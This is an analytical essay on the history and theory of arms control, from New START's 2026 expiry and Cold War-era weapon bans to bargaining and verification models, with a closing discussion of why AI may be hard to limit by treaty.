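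Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, though his government said it would keep to the numerical limits. He called it absurd to let Americans inspect Russian nuclear bases while, he claimed, Western countries were helping Ukraine attack them. Ukrainian drones had struck a Russian bomber base two months earlier, so the security concern was plausible. Suspension was also a way to pressure Washington over the war. The treaty provided for withdrawal but not suspension, and the United States called the Russian move legally invalid.

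In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Moscow said it received no response, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, which relays Russian state media. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*, from the Russian newspaper, explains that the United States did not want to restrict its arsenal while China was expanding its own, and would consider a new agreement only if China took part.

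Refusing even a one-year limit would normally suggest that a government expects to gain from having no limit. Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, made that accusation against the United States in *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He said that Washington wanted to be free to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", apparently meaning the spare warheads it can load onto existing missiles. Gatilov was speaking for one side of the dispute, but the United States does have this capability. Russia also has MIRVs and spare warheads, and satellites still cannot see how many warheads are on a missile, so the United States had a reason to distrust an offer that did not restore inspections.

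The growth of China's nuclear arsenal is a less convincing reason for refusing to extend the limits by one year. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*, puts that arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with over 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. One more year of limits would have changed that ratio very little. A longer treaty could have included a clause letting the parties exceed the limits if other countries built up their forces, like the one in the London Naval Treaty of 1930.

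No treaty had replaced New START by late November 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal in February to avoid drastic steps for six months, but Kommersant later wrote that the United States and Russia had no tacit understanding and were not holding talks on a new agreement. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they did not agree to any limits. Trump said, "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them."

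The three governments also disagree about who should go first and whose weapons should count. China says the United States and Russia must make substantial cuts before it accepts limits. The United States wants China included from the start. Russia wants any future talks to take account of the British and French arsenals. France announced in March that it would enlarge its arsenal and stop disclosing how large it is.

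## Bans agreed before a weapon proved useful, 1959–1995

The United States and the Soviet Union joined treaties against weapons that hardly anyone had built, even as they expanded their nuclear arsenals. These treaties seem to contradict the idea that uncertainty about a weapon's value is enough to prevent agreement, but governments might have signed them for several reasons. They might not have known who would gain from the weapon, which would make these cases examples of the veil of uncertainty. They might have expected the weapon to be worth little to anyone. Or negotiators might have drafted the ban so narrowly that everything useful stayed lawful.

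| Treaty | What it bans | What it leaves open | Right to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests and nuclear explosions in Antarctica | Soldiers and military equipment doing peaceful work | Very limited, and only after 1991 |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit; bases and weapons tests on the Moon | Other weapons in orbit, missiles that pass through space, spy satellites | One year's notice |
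| Seabed Treaty (1971) | Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction fixed to the seabed | Submarines, listening devices, a state's own 12-mile coastal zone | Three months' notice |
| Environmental modification convention (1977) | Hostile use of natural processes with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects | Research, peaceful use and smaller effects | No clause |
| Protocol on blinding lasers (1995) | Use and transfer of lasers designed to blind permanently | Dazzlers, range-finders and lasers aimed at equipment | One year's notice |

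### Antarctica and outer space

Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. None had a significant military force on the continent, and distance and ice made it a poor place for one. Several governments worried more about what others might do there. Britain, Argentina and Chile claimed overlapping territory, and in 1952 Argentine sailors had fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The United States did not want Soviet bases in Antarctica, and countries in the southern hemisphere did not want nuclear tests nearby.

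The Antarctic Treaty set territorial claims aside and allowed each of its twelve original signatories to inspect any station at any time. The Soviet Union accepted these inspections while refusing to admit inspectors at home. This fits Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off, since inspecting a research station in Antarctica would expose few military secrets.

Nuclear weapons in orbit also looked unattractive by the time states signed the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967. An orbiting bomb passes over its target only at certain times, is harder to control than a missile in a silo, and may break down where nobody can repair it. In September 1962 the American deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said the United States had no programme to put such weapons in orbit. Each superpower was acquiring thousands of warheads on Earth, so a few hidden in space would have changed little.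 This helps explain why the superpowers accepted a ban without any right to inspect satellites before launch. Scharre and Lamberth write that the treaty requires states to let others view launches, but the text only requires states to consider requests to do so.

The treaty's ban on weapons in orbit covers only weapons of mass destruction, so the Soviet Union did not break it by test-firing a cannon from its Salyut 3 space station in 1975. The Soviet Union also deployed a missile that would enter orbit and come down on its target before completing a full circuit. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, revealed the missile in November 1967 and said it did not violate the treaty.

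The Outer Space Treaty's 1967 ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit has faced a harder test since February 2024, when American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit. Russia denied this, but two months later it vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban. A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable many satellites at once, and armies depend on satellites far more than they did in 1967. Such a weapon may therefore be more useful now than it was then to a state that relies on satellites less than its rival does.

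### The seabed, the weather and blinding lasers

In March 1969 the Soviet Union proposed banning all military use of the seabed. The United States had listening devices on the ocean floor to track Soviet submarines. It would accept a ban only on weapons of mass destruction, and its version prevailed. Both countries already had nuclear missiles on submarines, which could move and hide, so a launcher fixed to the seabed would have offered them little.

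The environmental modification convention followed an actual attempt to use the weather in war. From 1967 to 1972 American aircraft seeded clouds over Laos and nearby areas to increase rain on North Vietnamese supply routes, but the military could not measure the effect. In July 1972 the United States renounced the hostile use of climate modification even if later research showed that it would work, almost the opposite of Mahan's position on gas in 1899. Five years later the convention extended a similar promise to other states. It had no withdrawal clause, but it allowed research to continue. Its negotiators understood "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean months or about a season, so states could still use techniques with smaller and briefer effects unless those effects were severe.

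Blinding lasers were much closer to use in battle. By 1995 a Chinese company was offering one for sale, and the United States had developed a laser that soldiers could mount on a rifle. The American defence secretary, William Perry, renounced lasers designed to blind permanently in September, and the parties to the CCW adopted the protocol the following month. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the protocol defines the banned lasers by purpose rather than power, covering those "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. A range-finder that accidentally blinds someone remains lawful. Armies can also use dazzlers, which blind an enemy temporarily, so they lost little from the ban.

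### Why states signed

The weapons' low expected value is the most convincing explanation for these bans, because it fits all five treaties. The space, seabed and laser bans also had to be narrow, because broader ones would have affected equipment that armed forces already used. The seabed negotiations are the clearest example, as the United States rejected a broad ban that threatened its listening devices and accepted a narrow one that spared them.

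The veil of uncertainty may have helped states agree to ban weather warfare. Neither superpower knew who would master it, and a deliberate flood or drought might spread to friendly countries. But five years of cloud seeding had achieved little for the United States, so officials could also have concluded that the weapon was not worth keeping. The veil explains the Seabed Treaty poorly, because the United States knew exactly which of its systems a broad ban would harm.

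These cases show that uncertainty alone does not prevent agreement. A weapon with a low expected value can still have considerable option value if there is a small chance it will become decisive. Governments signed anyway, either because they gave that chance little weight or because they thought they could withdraw in time. The cases are much weaker evidence about AI, which many governments already expect to be decisive.

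### Biological weapons

Lamberth and Scharre list biological weapons among the successful pre-emptive bans, but the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 doesn't really belong there. Japan had already spread plague in China during the Second World War, and the United States had a stockpile until the early 1970s. The convention is still relevant because governments were uncertain how useful biological weapons would be in war.

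On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work to defensive research. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the army that releases them. The United States also had nuclear weapons, and Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that it would use them to respond to a germ attack.

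Low military value was only part of the reason the United States gave up biological weapons. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that germs sprayed from aircraft could cover very large areas. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised Kissinger, argued that the United States had no need for a cheap weapon of mass destruction and should avoid showing poorer countries how to make one. Restraint kept more options open, because the United States could resume the work later but could not undo what others learned from a successful programme.

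Britain proposed in 1969 to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which more armies wanted to keep. The Soviet Union accepted this in 1971, and states signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972. They promised never to develop, produce or keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective justification. A laboratory may therefore keep anthrax to test a vaccine but may not grow tonnes of it for bombs.

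The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975 without inspectors. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union or any other permanent member could veto action. Nixon could accept this because he had already given up the American programme without asking for anything in return. Verification mattered less to him than it did in talks on nuclear missiles, because Soviet cheating would not have persuaded him that the United States needed germ weapons of its own.

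The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. In 1973 and 1974 it created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that developed germs for military use. The programme as a whole eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The scientist Yuri Ovchinnikov had persuaded Soviet leaders that genetic engineering could produce better weapons, so they may have come to value germ weapons more at about the time they signed. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the United States was cheating too.

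In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the plant but could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992. American, British and Russian officials then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped a few years later without establishing what had become of the Soviet military laboratories.

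Inspectors might not have caught the programme either, since a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. From 1995 states negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections to the convention. In another example of the transparency–security trade-off, the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch determined cheats and would put American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk.

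### Defining a chemical weapon by its purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which states signed in January 1993, banned a proven weapon, since armies had known for decades what gas could do. But its drafters had to deal with uncertainty about chemistry, because a list of banned poisons would become outdated as soon as someone invented a new one.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that suit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, protection against chemical attack and policing. A state may therefore keep chlorine to purify water, but may not drop it on a town to poison the inhabitants. Unlike the Hague declaration of 1899, this definition covers gas released from cylinders.

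The convention includes lists of chemicals for inspectors to monitor. Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists developed in secret, were not on the lists when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, but they were already chemical weapons under the convention's general definition. States added them to the lists the following year so that inspectors could monitor them routinely.

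The biological convention uses a similar definition, so a good definition isn't enough without monitoring. The chemical convention has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which checked that members destroyed their declared stockpiles and confirmed in 2023 that they had finished. Even so, Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Inspectors can measure how much of a chemical a state holds, but they often have to infer its intended use.

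A definition by purpose can also produce odd results. Scharre and Lamberth note that police may use tear gas against rioters, but soldiers may not use it against enemy troops. A military exception would have made it harder for soldiers under attack to tell whether a gas was tear gas or something lethal.

### Which bans last

Legal scholars have tried to identify what successful bans have in common. In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof (2015) asks whether states could successfully ban autonomous weapons. Scharre and Lamberth summarise her eight factors and compare them with six from Sean Watts, another legal scholar.

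Crootof thinks a ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, has shown little military value, or does what other weapons can also do. A ban also has a better chance if it is narrow and clear, builds on an earlier rule, and has public support, and if enough states join, including those that make or use the weapon. She considers public support far from decisive.

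Watts covers regulation of any kind as well as bans. In his account, states resist limits on weapons that are effective, that armies have already deployed widely, or whose wounds military doctors know how to treat. Notorious weapons are easier to limit. Powerful states often try to control weapons that threaten the existing order, but they rarely succeed. He finds a mixed record for new weapons, so novelty alone is a poor predictor of whether states will accept limits.

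Lamberth and Scharre distinguish whether states want a limit from whether they can make it work. A state's interest in a limit depends on the weapon's military value compared with its perceived horror. Whether the limit works depends on clear rules, the ability of armed forces to obey them, some way to check compliance, and how many states must take part. They advise drafters of early bans to define a weapon by its intended purpose, because drafters are unlikely to predict its technical details correctly.

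Military value is a major factor in all three accounts, and the five treaties above support this. But Scharre and Lamberth argue that states sometimes ban useful weapons too. Gas, for example, forces soldiers to fight in masks, which slows them down and makes it harder to see and shoot, yet most armies have given it up.

These lists of cases are seriously limited as evidence. They mostly contain weapons that somebody tried to regulate, so they reveal little about weapons that governments never agreed to discuss. Scholars also judge a weapon's value after the event, and may conclude that an army stopped using a weapon because it was ineffective when the real reason was the ban or fear of retaliation. Nobody can tell whether the seabed treaty prevented anything, since the superpowers may have had no wish to put missiles there.

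Several advantages also tend to occur together. The Seabed Treaty had a simple rule and covered a weapon of little value that only a few states could have built, so it cannot show which of these advantages mattered. Some criteria are flexible enough to explain almost any result. Scharre and Lamberth say complete bans work better than rules that permit some uses, but they also attribute the laser ban's success to how much it permits. Their lists are more useful for finding weaknesses in a proposed treaty than for calculating its chances.

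A ban's success can also be temporary. In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth counted the ban on anti-personnel mines among those that had largely succeeded, but in 2025 five member states decided to leave it.

### Paying to get mines back

The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention of 1997 (the Ottawa Convention) forbids states to use, make, store or transfer mines that explode when a person steps on or disturbs them. Armies had used such mines for decades, so the convention's members knew what they were giving up. China, Russia and the United States never joined (Delval and Rogers 2026, *Legality and Reality*), so Russia's neighbours that joined accepted a ban that did not bind Russia.

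On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly called for withdrawal from the Ottawa Treaty, according to Baltic Sentinel's *Baltic States and Poland Withdraw from Ottawa Treaty on Anti-Personnel Mines*. Finland made the same decision two weeks later.

| State | Ratified or acceded | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
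| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The convention requires a departing state to explain why it is leaving. Estonia wanted "the broadest possible flexibility of action" and assumed that mines "could have a considerable role" in slowing an invasion, according to its notification in the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025). This argument rests almost entirely on option value. Latvia also wanted to keep its options open, but in the United Nations' *Latvia* (2025) it claimed more firmly that nothing else could replace mines.

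Lithuania wrote in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2025) that mines would strengthen its barriers and wear down enemy troops psychologically. It added that Russia had used them extensively in Ukraine even though Ukraine was a party to the ban. Poland complained in the United Nations' *Poland* (2025) that enemies could exploit the "military asymmetry" its restraint created. That asymmetry had existed since Poland joined the ban, but it seemed much more dangerous after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

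Finland's case shows how much money and time it can take to recover an option. Finland destroyed more than a million mines between 2012 and 2015, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Finland*. It now plans to buy a million for about €100 million, according to Helsinki Times's *Finland plans to buy one million landmines for €100 million*. The army hopes to sign contracts by the end of 2027 and have Finnish factories producing mines by 2028. It could also buy abroad, but many of Finland's partners still belong to the convention and cannot sell it mines. The price is modest for a national defence budget, but the delay could matter more, because Finland expects to start making mines about two years after it regained the legal right to have them.

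Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). The Mine Ban Treaty still has 162 parties, including Lebanon, which joined recently. In *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, Abramson (2026) reports that some of the remaining members acknowledged the departing states' security concerns, while others said no military benefit could justify the harm mines do to civilians.

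The withdrawal clause also gave Russia's neighbours a reason to leave well before any war began. A state must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when that period ends, it remains bound until the war is over. Ukraine, already at war, tried to get around this in July 2025 by declaring the convention suspended. The other parties replied in December that the convention does not allow suspension, but the Landmine Monitor, an annual report on mine use, found in 2026 that Ukraine was using and producing mines.

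## How scholars came to explain the rarity of agreements, 1995–2026

Finland and its neighbours left the mine ban because the danger they faced had changed. Rivals negotiating a treaty can foresee that the danger facing one of them may also change, and this can stop them from signing. Political scientists developed this argument first for war and then for arms control.

### The promise a stronger state will not keep

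War costs both sides something, so rivals should prefer to agree in advance on roughly the settlement that fighting would bring. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to do this. He found most of the standard answers incomplete. For example, leaders may find war attractive because they expect to gain more from it than it costs, but this doesn't explain why the two sides can't find a settlement they would both like better.

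Fearon thought two answers held up. The first is that leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals do not, and have reason to exaggerate both to get better terms, so rivals cannot take their word. The second is the commitment problem, in which at least one side would later have an incentive to break the bargain.

A shift in power can create such a problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that North and South dispute land that yields 100 a year for two years. North would have a 70% chance of winning a war today. The war would cost each side 10 and settle who gets the land for both years, so North can expect 130 from fighting (70% of 200, minus 10) and South 50. If they split the income 70 to 30 each year, North gets 140 and South gets 60, so both do better than by fighting.

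But South is building a weapon that will cut North's chance of winning to 30% next year. North could then expect only 20 from a war, and South would offer it no more than that. Even if South handed over all 100 this year, North would end up with 120, less than the 130 it can expect from attacking now. South would promise to keep giving North 70, but North knows that South will have no reason to keep that promise once it has the weapon.

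A smaller shift would not cause a war. If North's chance of winning fell only to 60%, it could expect 50 next year, and South could offer it enough this year to make waiting worthwhile. Fearon therefore blames preventive war on states' inability to make binding promises rather than on the growth of a rival's power alone.

The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies his argument to AI. It argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The commitment problem creates this risk only if the other state expects the new system to change the balance of power. A government that doubts this has less reason to attack, so uncertainty about AI's military value may reduce the risk of pre-emptive war even though it makes treaties harder to write.

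### Why a lasting deal is harder to negotiate

Many scholars in the 1980s thought that states were more likely to cooperate if they expected to deal with each other for decades, because each could retaliate if the other cheated. The two superpowers, for instance, could leave each other's spy satellites alone because each could answer an attack in kind. Scholars called this effect of future dealings on present choices the "shadow of the future".

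Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepted that a long shadow of the future makes a treaty easier to enforce, but argued that it also makes the treaty harder to reach. States must first choose an agreement to enforce, and there are nearly always many ways to write it. Both sides may prefer any of these to no agreement and still disagree about which is best. Each can hold out in the hope that the other will give way, and neither knows the least the other would accept.

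A state gains more by holding out for better terms when the treaty will last longer. Suppose a treaty would save each state 5 a year, and one of them believes it could get 6 by refusing to sign for a while. Each year it delays, it forgoes the 5 it would have saved. If the treaty will last three years, the better terms would add only 3 in total, so the state should sign now. If the treaty will last 25 years, they would add 25 (ignoring the preference for earlier gains), so the state could hold out for four years and still come out ahead, and its rival can make the same calculation.

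Fearon thinks this may explain the early Cold War arms competition better than the older theory does. The explanation is hard to test, though, because a government holding out for better terms behaves much like one that wants no treaty. The fear of going first, which helped defeat the Baruch Plan, would also produce a long standoff.

The argument may be a reason to offer a cautious government a short treaty, since there is less to haggle over. But a short treaty is also harder to enforce, because in its last year neither side has much future cooperation to lose by cheating, unless both expect to renew it.

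### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25 years

In 2001 the political scientist Barbara Koremenos argued that states choose a fixed term and plan to renegotiate when they expect an agreement to benefit them all but do not know how it will divide the benefits. A permanent agreement could leave one of them stuck with a bad bargain, while a fixed term lets them see how the agreement works and then adjust it. Renegotiation takes time and effort, so the term should be long enough for them to learn something but short enough that an unlucky state can bear the result.

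Her main case was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. It required every member except the five recognised nuclear powers to give up nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to last indefinitely, but Italy and West Germany, which had no nuclear weapons, objected. They could not know whether their allies would still protect them in thirty years, or whether the treaty would hold back their nuclear industries. West German officials also worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets during their visits (Vaynman and Volpe 2023, *Dual Use Deception*).

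The negotiators set an initial term of 25 years from the treaty's entry into force in 1970. A conference would then decide, by a majority of the members, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. The text did not give the conference the option of letting the treaty lapse, so its supporters faced much less risk of losing it than supporters of the 1899 balloon ban, which expired unless governments renewed it.

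In May 1995 the members extended the NPT indefinitely, without a vote. Koremenos's theory can account for this, because by then most members had learned they could live with the treaty and had little need for another trial period. But Indonesia and several other states had preferred a series of 25-year periods, which would have preserved their leverage over the nuclear powers. To win general acceptance, the conference also adopted stronger reviews, a disarmament programme that included a nuclear test ban by 1996, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The members that gave up the fixed term lost their best means of enforcing these promises. States signed a test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle East zone does not exist.

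A fixed duration helps most when states learn that an agreement suits nearly everyone. A state that the agreement turns out to favour may accept new terms only to stop the others from leaving.

### How much cheating a treaty has to catch

Koremenos focused on states whose interests might change while they complied. Coe and Vaynman modeled the other danger, secret cheating. Their model has two states, here called the monitor and the builder. In each period the monitor either offers the builder a division of whatever they dispute or takes a costly action, such as sanctions, an arms build-up or war. The builder decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. It may then try to develop a new weapon. If the attempt fails, it can try again in the next period.

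Under a deal, the builder promises not to arm and the monitor gives it more than its present strength would command. If the monitor catches the builder cheating, the deal ends. The monitor may miss an attempt but never accuses an innocent builder. A deal without inspection can then hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The figures in this table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
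|---|---|---|
| δ | What a benefit next period is worth compared with the same benefit now | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that secret arming succeeds in one period | 0.05 or 0.15 |
| τ | Chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not succeeded | To be found |
| S | What the two states together save by having a deal | 2 |
| k | Cost to the builder of one attempt | 0.05 |
| W | What the builder can expect once it has the weapon | 5.5 |
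| V | What the builder can expect if the deal collapses first | 0.5 |

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. With probability λ the builder gets the weapon and improves its prospects from V to W, but the attempt uses resources k. The left-hand side is what the builder risks by cheating. The monitor can offer a reward of at most S, because beyond that it would be better off without a deal. The builder loses this reward if it gets the weapon, which everyone then sees, or if it fails and the monitor catches it. The probability of losing the reward is therefore λ + τ(1 − λ).

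If λ is 0.05, the condition becomes 0.095 + 1.805τ ≥ 0.1875, so the monitor must be able to detect about 5% of failed attempts. If λ is 0.15, it becomes 0.285 + 1.615τ ≥ 0.6625, and the monitor must detect about 23%. A builder that can arm three times as fast therefore needs more than four times as much watching. (The example keeps S at 2 by assuming that, without a deal, the states would fall into a conflict that wastes 2 in total, however fast the builder can arm.)

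How much a state could gain by cheating matters too. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads would change the balance much less.

The model assumes that both states know all these quantities, including the weapon's value, and that the only uncertainty is whether the builder is arming. With a new technology, they may not know what the weapon would be worth. If it might improve the builder's prospects by 10 instead of 5, the required detection rate at the faster speed rises from 23% to 67%, and a monitor that cannot rule out the larger improvement has to plan for it. Uncertainty about a weapon's value can therefore block a deal by raising the amount of inspection a careful government demands.

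### How much inspectors may learn

If spies and satellites cannot detect enough, the builder can admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspectors learned only whether the builder was arming, some deal would always be possible, even on a decisive weapon that the builder could make quickly and the monitor could counter only slowly. With perfect monitoring, a builder that started to arm would face the same reaction as it would have without a treaty. The monitor would be no worse off for having signed, and both states would have saved the cost of competing until then.

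This assumes that signing an agreement doesn't slow the monitoring state's response to cheating. But a state that has closed its laboratories and factories under a mutual ban may need years to reopen them, as Finland has found with mines. Monitoring would then have to detect cheating early enough to also allow for this delay.

In practice, the transparency–security trade-off hinders agreements. What inspectors learn must also not improve the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal.

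In the example, the value at stake over the whole future is 20. Without inspections, the monitor can expect 17.5 from a conflict and the builder 0.5. The conflict destroys the remaining 2. The next table uses the faster builder, with λ at 0.15, and assumes that inspections improve the monitor's prospects without further reducing the builder's.

| Gain to the monitor from what inspectors learn | Savings left for a deal | Detection needed |
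|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 37% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 64% |
| 1.3 | 0.7 | Nearly 100% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | No level is enough |

As inspectors learn more, the monitor has more to gain from a conflict and less to gain from a deal. That leaves a smaller reward for the builder, so the inspectors must catch more cheating to deter it. Suppose inspectors who would catch 40% of attempts also learn enough to add 0.8 to the monitor's prospects. They would then need to catch 51%, but inspectors able to do that would learn still more. If what they learn always raises the required detection rate faster than their actual rate improves, no level of inspection can satisfy both sides.

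This is a commitment problem like South's, but on the inspecting side. The monitor would like to promise to use the inspectors' reports only to check compliance, but the builder cannot rely on that promise. In the appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman add that, in their model, a builder without a deal keeps inspectors out even though everyone knows it is arming. It does so to protect its position in a possible conflict, so refusing inspections is poor evidence of a hidden weapon.

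### Iraq, Iran and the 40% figure

The American government took Iraq's obstruction of UN inspectors as evidence that it was hiding weapons. After the Gulf War of 1991, the inspectors searched the country for weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had hidden much of its biological programme, which came to light only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still kept obstructing inspectors, above all at Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Office.

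The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but they were also where Saddam lived. The Special Security Office was responsible for concealing weapons programmes and for protecting him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Most senior American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

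Coe and Vaynman even argue that, without the trade-off, inspections would have reassured the United States and the war would not have happened. The recordings are strong evidence of why Iraq resisted. The claim about the war is weaker because it assumes that the United States would have accepted a disarmed Iraq under Saddam. The US government was already trying to overthrow him and may have wanted more than disarmament.

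The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran handled the trade-off by leaving some sites unmonitored. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, which revealed little else about Iran's defences, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Critics called this a weakness, but Coe and Vaynman reply that a deal covering the bases might have been too dangerous for Iran to accept, since inspectors could have identified targets for a later attack.

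An international agency can ease the problem if it reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides then have to trust it to detect cheating and to keep everything else secret, as Egel and Vaynman (2021) note in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*. After the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq, a government has some reason to doubt that an agency would keep what it learns secret.

Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on Iraq, the powers between the world wars and the Cold War superpowers. They calculate that arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's inflation-adjusted military spending over two centuries. From this they infer that the trade-off probably explains a large share of the cases in which states failed to limit their weapons.

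The figure measures what these rivalries cost, not how much of that spending a treaty would have prevented. It includes military spending that would have continued under any plausible agreement, and money that governments spent for reasons unrelated to inspection. Three settings can also account for much of the spending but few of the occasions on which rivals failed to agree. Coe and Vaynman chose these settings for their variety, which is a sensible way to test whether a theory holds in different circumstances, but the settings are not a random sample.

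### Telling civil from military uses

Whether inspection is dangerous depends partly on the technology. Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so calling a technology "dual-use" does not by itself explain why states have limited warships and not drones. Vaynman and Volpe replace the label with two measures. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they could convert it from one use to the other. If the two uses look alike, a monitor needs more information to detect cheating.

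They call the second measure integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Deeper integration makes each inspection more revealing. Inspectors learn little about a country's army from visiting a nuclear power plant, but at a drone factory they may learn about many other drones, including commercial ones whose designs a competitor would like to copy.

Vaynman and Volpe applied both measures to 24 military technologies. Some changed over time, which gave them 29 cases.

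| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Satellites before 1970 and long-range missiles after it. States reached agreements with few technical obstacles. | Warships, aircraft and artillery. States checked from outside or restricted the inspectors. |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear and chemical technology. States could accept intrusive inspections. | Drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and spacecraft since 1970. Almost no agreements. |

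They call the last combination a "dead zone", because a monitor has to inspect closely and the other side cannot safely allow it. The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

Space technology moved into the dead zone during the Cold War. Early satellites did few things, and American intelligence could usually tell what they were for. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The superpowers discussed limits on anti-satellite weapons three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as such a weapon. The Americans refused but struggled to prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections could reveal too much about American satellites.

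That report is good evidence that officials recognised both problems, but it doesn't show that these problems decided the outcome. The administration had begun its missile-defence programme the year before and wanted to keep its options in space, so the difficulty of verification was a convenient objection as well as a real one.

Coe and Vaynman credited the missile limits of 1972 to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe offer a different explanation, that Soviet missiles had become easier to distinguish from space rockets. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same rockets and launch sites. By 1971 the missiles sat in silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known centres, so analysts could easily tell them apart. The two explanations are compatible, since satellites are more useful when the things they photograph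 look different. But better satellites, more distinct missiles and Soviet parity all came at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. A program's purpose may be visible only in its code, and an inspector who could read the code might learn about many other military and commercial systems that use similar methods. They doubt that uncertainty about AI is the main obstacle. They argue that states can write flexible treaties to cope with uncertainty, and that states have also failed to limit well-understood technologies such as motor vehicles. They expect inspection to remain a problem after the uncertainty has faded.

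The example of motor vehicles shows that states can refuse limits without being uncertain, but uncertainty may still hinder agreements where it exists. The forecast about AI also goes beyond the data, because Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only enable or improve other weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, and much military AI belongs in that group. They excluded these technologies partly because states had little to gain from limiting them, so nobody knows whether states could have limited them had they wanted to.

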